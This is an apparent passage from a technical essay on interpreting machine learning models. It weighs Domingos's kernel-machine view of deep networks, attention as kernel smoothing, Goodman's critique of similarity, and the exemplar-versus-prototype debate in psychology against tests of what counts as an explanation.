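Even if few people can use a list of example weights, the averaging form might help researchers understand networks in general. In *Uncovering secrets of the “black box”*, an interview with his university's Allen School, Domingos argues that people can't control what they don't understand, and that his theorem will make it much easier to understand what a deep network is doing.

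### What the kernel form is supposed to explain

Domingos claims that the kernel form "greatly ameliorates" the opacity of networks, mainly because of what it implies about the parameters. He describes these seemingly arbitrary numbers as a superposition of the training examples, because training adds every example, represented by its gradients, into one total. In the interview, he compares this to replacing 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 with 3 × 21, which gives the same answer without storing the 5, 7 and 9 separately.

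This helps explain how a network of fixed size can use a huge training set. It also shows why one can't tell from the parameters which examples mattered, since 21 could equally well be 6 + 7 + 8. Splitting the total up again requires a record of the training run.

Domingos also uses the theorem to explain why a tiny change to an image can make a network mistake a car for an ostrich. Kernel methods often do badly on queries far from the training data, especially when the inputs have many dimensions, and he expects the same of networks. But a slightly altered photograph is still very close to the original, and such a change barely affects an ordinary kernel smoother's prediction. On the three-point data, moving the query from 3 to 3.01 changes the Gaussian smoother's prediction from 1.791 to 1.793. A network's prediction can change sharply only if its own kernel differs sharply between two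 nearly identical images. The theorem doesn't show whether the kernel does this, and it applies equally to networks trained by gradient descent to resist such changes.

In the interview, Domingos compares a model's failures to holes in a cheese and says that we now understand better where the holes are. One could test this by using the kernel to predict which images the network will get wrong before running it on them. His paper contains no such experiments.

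His most far-reaching conclusion is that deep learning may not discover new representations. He argues that a network relies on features fixed in advance, the gradients of a predefined function, and that gradient descent only selects among them. The function is fixed in advance, but its gradients depend on the parameters, which depend on the labels. In the model $y=w^2x$, the similarity of the same two inputs rose to 8 or to 32 depending on one label. In the frozen-kernel experiments, a kernel from the end of training also worked much better than one from the start. That improvement is what most people mean by learning a representation, so the theorem redescribes representation learning without showing that it doesn't happen.

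The formula also holds for networks that have learned nothing useful. A large network can fit randomly shuffled training labels, and although its predictions for new inputs will be worthless, they are still sums over training examples weighted by a path kernel. Explaining why one network works and another doesn't requires examining their particular kernels and residuals.

### Borrowing theory from an older method

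A better argument for rewriting a model is that results already proved about an older method can then apply to it. For example, the theory of kernel ridge regression applies to infinitely wide networks, and the removal formula applies to any ridge regression on fixed features. But a result applies only if the model meets its conditions, which is why the variance formula for linear smoothers doesn't apply to forests.

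Domingos also points out that a kernel can incorporate useful properties of a network's design, such as a convolutional network's ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image.

In *“Attention”, “Transformers”, in Neural Network “Large Language Models”*, Shalizi contrasts two reactions to the discovery that attention is a kernel smoother: "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" and "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" Both accept the same algebra, but the second leads to further questions. Many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model, so Shalizi asks what else we are missing about tools we think we understand. Kernel smoothing alone can't explain the success of language models, because the older methods used it too.

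Shalizi also admits that the comparison won't help everyone. He read the 2017 paper that introduced transformers several times and could follow the mathematics, but he didn't understand what attention was for until he recognised it as kernel smoothing. A new name can therefore help someone who knows the older method understand the model, even if it adds no new fact about it.

Sometimes the older theory does supply new facts. Shalizi points out that a language model with a fixed maximum context is a finite-order Markov model, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on a fixed number of previous tokens. Such a model can't exactly represent some very simple sequences, such as random 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. Continuing this sequence correctly only requires remembering whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far, but a run can be longer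 than any fixed context. This limit follows from the Markov description and would be hard to guess without it. Shalizi doesn't know whether it matters in practice, and a system that can save notes to a file and read them back can avoid it.

### Goodman's objection to similarity

Every averaging form depends on a similarity score, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that similarity explains very little.

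If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything else, because any two things have something in common. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties makes every pair equally similar, if belonging to any class of things counts as a property. Among the inputs 0, 1 and 2, for example, 0 and 1 share two properties, membership of {0, 1} and of {0, 1, 2}, and 0 and 2 also share two. In a world of $n$ things, every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties.

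Even if we count only the important properties, which ones are important depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, the pilot cares about a suitcase's weight, its owner cares about its destination, and a bystander may notice only its colour.

Stating how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman argues that it also makes the word "similar" superfluous. For example, "the two suitcases are similar in that both weigh 20 kilograms" only means that both weigh 20 kilograms.

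Goodman applies the argument to prediction as well. He is certain that the future will resemble the past in some way, but not in which way, because any new point on a graph lies on some curve through the earlier points. With the three-point data, a label of 3 at input 3 continues the straight line, and a label of 9 continues the curve $y=x+x(x-1)(x-2)$, which also passes through all three points. Goodman suggests that our practice of prediction may determine what we count as similar, instead of the other way round. This is true of a trained network, because training adjusts the features until the predictions fit the labels, and the similarity scores come from those features. So saying that the network made a prediction because certain examples were similar partly means that it had learned to make such predictions.

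Another of Goodman's examples shows how a list of neighbours can mislead. One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, a query's nearest training examples may each resemble it in a different way. A reader who looks for what they all have in common could then find nothing, or settle on something the model never used.

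### Finding out what counts as similar

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) take Goodman's critique seriously but argue that similarity is still a viable concept. People's judgements of similarity change with context, but in systematic ways that researchers can study.

In an experiment by Amos Tversky, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky had predicted the change from the way other people sorted the countries into groups. With Poland in the set, they grouped Austria with Sweden, which fitted the political divisions of the time. With Norway in the set, they grouped Austria with Hungary, its neighbour.

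Medin and colleagues also object that Goodman's analysis leaves out how people combine several properties into one judgement. Experiments suggest that people multiply the effects of matches and mismatches instead of adding them, as a Gaussian kernel does. If two houses score 0.5 on size and 0.5 on age, their overall similarity is 0.25, and a large difference on either feature is enough to make them dissimilar. Similarity in many respects also supports guesses about properties nobody has checked, which a single shared property seldom does.

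This reply works for a machine learning model if someone can state what its similarity measure depends on. The patch formula for image generators meets this requirement from the start because it compares the pixels in a small window. In the parity problem, a recursive feature machine's matrix shows which two entries of the input matter.

The path kernel also has an exact definition, but calculating the kernel requires the whole network at every stage of training, so it contains everything the network learned. Explaining why the network treats two photographs alike now means explaining why their gradients point in similar directions, which is no easier.

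### Stored examples or abstractions

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people sort things into categories by averaging over examples. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* describes the two sides. On exemplar accounts, a person who sees an unfamiliar bird compares it with individual birds she remembers, while on prototype accounts she compares it with an abstract bird that has all the typical features.

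Early evidence that people categorise using prototypes included their tendency to "recognise" a typical pattern they had never seen. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* recounts that, within the same decade, other researchers showed that calculations using only the known examples could produce the same behaviour.

An exemplar model can rate the unseen average of a category above the examples it has stored, without storing a prototype. Suppose it has stored two members of a category, at 0 and 4 on some scale, and scores each item by adding up its Gaussian similarities to both. With a bandwidth of 1, the stored item at 0 scores 1.00 and the unseen average, 2, scores 0.27. With a bandwidth of 4, the stored item scores 1.61 and the average scores 1.76. *“Schema Abstraction” in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) presents a fuller memory model built on this principle,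 which stores each experience separately but can retrieve a prototype when given the name of a category.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, gave a general reason why such disputes are hard to settle. He was writing about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. His main point was that a representation predicts nothing until one specifies the processes that use it. Suppose a theory encodes what a person sees by a process $E$, transforms the result by $T$ and produces a response by $D$. If a function $f$ translates this theory's representations into those of a rival theory without losing any distinctions, the rival can use the processes

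$$E^*=f\circ E,\qquad T^*=f\circ T\circ f^{-1},\qquad D^*=D\circ f^{-1}$$

where $\circ$ means that the process on its right happens first. The rival then translates each representation back, carries out the original step and translates the result forward again, so it gives exactly the same responses. If each step also takes the same time, the two theories predict the same reaction times.

Anderson illustrated this with an experiment in which people had to recognise tilted letters. In one theory, people store a letter as a grid of dots and rotate the grid in small steps. In the other, they store statements about the letter's lines and angles, and change an angle by the same small steps. The second theory imitates the first without reconstructing the grid, so a theory that imitates another need not be more complicated.

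In 1990 Lawrence Barsalou applied this argument to categories and concluded that stored examples and abstractions are indistinguishable in general. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Barsalou (2016) notes that an abstraction can reproduce the effects of stored examples if it records which features go together, for example that large spoons tend to be wooden.

Hayes-Roth (1978) argued in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, partly because there need not be a reversible translation between the states of two rival theories.

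A model that stores its training examples and one that stores only an abstraction of them can agree on every query and still differ in what they can do when the data change. In least squares, for example, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give the same fitted line whether their labels are 0, 1 and 2 or 1, −1 and 3, so both data sets give a prediction of 3 for the query 3. If we then delete input 2 and refit, the first data set still gives 3, but the second gives −5. A model that stores the examples can compute these new predictions, but one that stores only the slope and intercept can't, because the original slope and intercept are the same for both data sets.

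Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice between theories, and that physiological data might settle it. Later researchers have compared exemplar and prototype models using behaviour and brain imaging. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, warned that experiments had concentrated on small, poorly separated categories and on performance at the end of learning, both of which may favour exemplar models. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* tested people on types of rock, using large categories and delayed tests, which should have favoured prototypes. The exemplar model still matched people's answers better than the prototype model did.

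Imaging studies look for brain activity that follows the similarity scores each model calculates. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* found evidence of both, with exemplar representations in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of autistic adolescents, activity followed the prototype model in four areas and the exemplar model in one. These results count against the view that people use only one kind of representation, but the studies tested particular models with particular processes, so they can't rule out every way one kind of representation could imitate the other.

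Domingos says in the interview that gradient descent only memorises the training examples and then compares new inputs with them. This may be a fair reading of the equation for the output, but it does not describe what the computer does. Unlike kNN-LM, which searches stored examples, an ordinary language model doesn't search its training text when it runs.

### Different parameters, identical attention

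Even someone who can read every parameter may be unable to choose between two accounts of what a model is doing. An attention score depends on the dot product of a query and a key. Let $u$ and $v$ be two token vectors, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the matrices that turn them into a query and a key. Shalizi points out that if we multiply both matrices by the same rotation $o$, every query and key changes, but the score doesn't:

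$$(o\,w_1u)\cdot(o\,w_2v)=u^\top w_1^\top o^\top o\,w_2v=(w_1u)\cdot(w_2v)$$

This works because $o^\top o$ is the identity matrix. Training also determines the token vectors, so we can change them too. If we replace every vector $x$ by $rx$, where $r$ is any invertible matrix, and multiply both $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the right by $r^{-1}$, all the scores stay the same.

Rescaling the query and keys can change which key is closest to the query without changing the attention weights, so closeness may not explain why a token got the most weight. With the query 3 and the keys 0, 1 and 2, the tokens got weights of 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, and the last token's key was closest to the query. If we divide the query by 10, multiply the keys by 10 and leave the values alone, the dot products are still 0, 3 and 6, so the weights and the output don't change. But the query is now 0.3 and the keys are 0, 10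 and 20, so the closest key belongs to the first token, which has the least weight.

An interpretation is safer if it uses only quantities that are the same in all these equivalent versions. The attention weights meet this condition, but the distances between queries and keys don't. The example weights from a network's last layer are also less arbitrary than the values of individual units, because they depend only on dot products between the learned features, which stay the same if we rotate the features or reorder the units. The path kernel's contributions are more arbitrary, because they can differ between two training runs that produce exactly the same model.

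### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that people call models interpretable for several reasons. One is that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. kNN meets this standard when the data set is small and the distance measure is simple. Rewriting other models as averages usually makes them harder to follow. For example, a network's prediction becomes a sum over similarities that each require millions of multiplications.

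People also call a prediction interpretable if they can trace it to the training data, and averaging forms are most useful for this. But example weights, path-kernel contributions and removal effects measure different things, so the right one to use depends on the question. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing a program's algorithm from knowing what happened on a particular run. The path kernel helps with the second, because it describes what happened during a particular training run.

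A third meaning is knowing the mechanism, the steps inside the model that lead from the query to the answer. Suppose a language model correctly adds 27 and 35. Its most influential training examples may be other sums, but a list of them won't show whether the model carries the 1 or does something else. Finding out would require studying the network's internal activity and changing it to see what happens. ModernNCA actually averages labels, so the averaging form accurately describes the last step of its mechanism, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the features that determine which examples count as close.

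### Three tests

We can test whether a new description explains a model by checking whether it is shorter than the old one, predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed, and lets us work out what to change.

A fair count of a description's length includes the similarity measure. For the path kernel of ResNet18, storing the model's state at every step of a 10,000-step training run would take about 450 gigabytes, before computing any similarities. Length also depends on what the reader already knows. "This resembles late 2008" is a short description for an economist because she can fill in the rest. A description can also be short but wrong, like the claim that a model always predicts the mean label.

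A prediction counts only if it could be wrong and someone can calculate it without first running the model on the query. The patch average passed this test for image generators. The theory that language models average the labels in a prompt incorrectly predicted the effect of the examples' order, but it can at least be tested, unlike the attention formula alone.

In the test of change, someone uses the description to choose an edit to the data or the model, then checks whether it works better than a random edit. Quirke and colleagues ran this test by removing the most influential training tokens.

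The table applies these tests to five descriptions.

| Description | Shorter? | Predicts new behaviour? | Tells us what to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial recipe for example weights | No | No | No |
| Exact path kernel | No | No; needs the trained network | Partly; a related score finds wrong labels |
| Attention as kernel smoothing | Yes, for one step | Very little without the learned matrices | Yes, when designing new kinds of attention |
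| Random forest as a weighted average | Sometimes, for a single prediction | Yes, for changed labels if the trees stay fixed | Partly; retraining can change the trees |
| Image generator as a patch average | Yes, given the training images | Yes, with varying accuracy | Yes, for the treatment of image edges |

A description can pass one test and fail another. For example, people can use MAGIC to decide which training examples to remove, but it doesn't give a shorter account of how the network reaches its answers.
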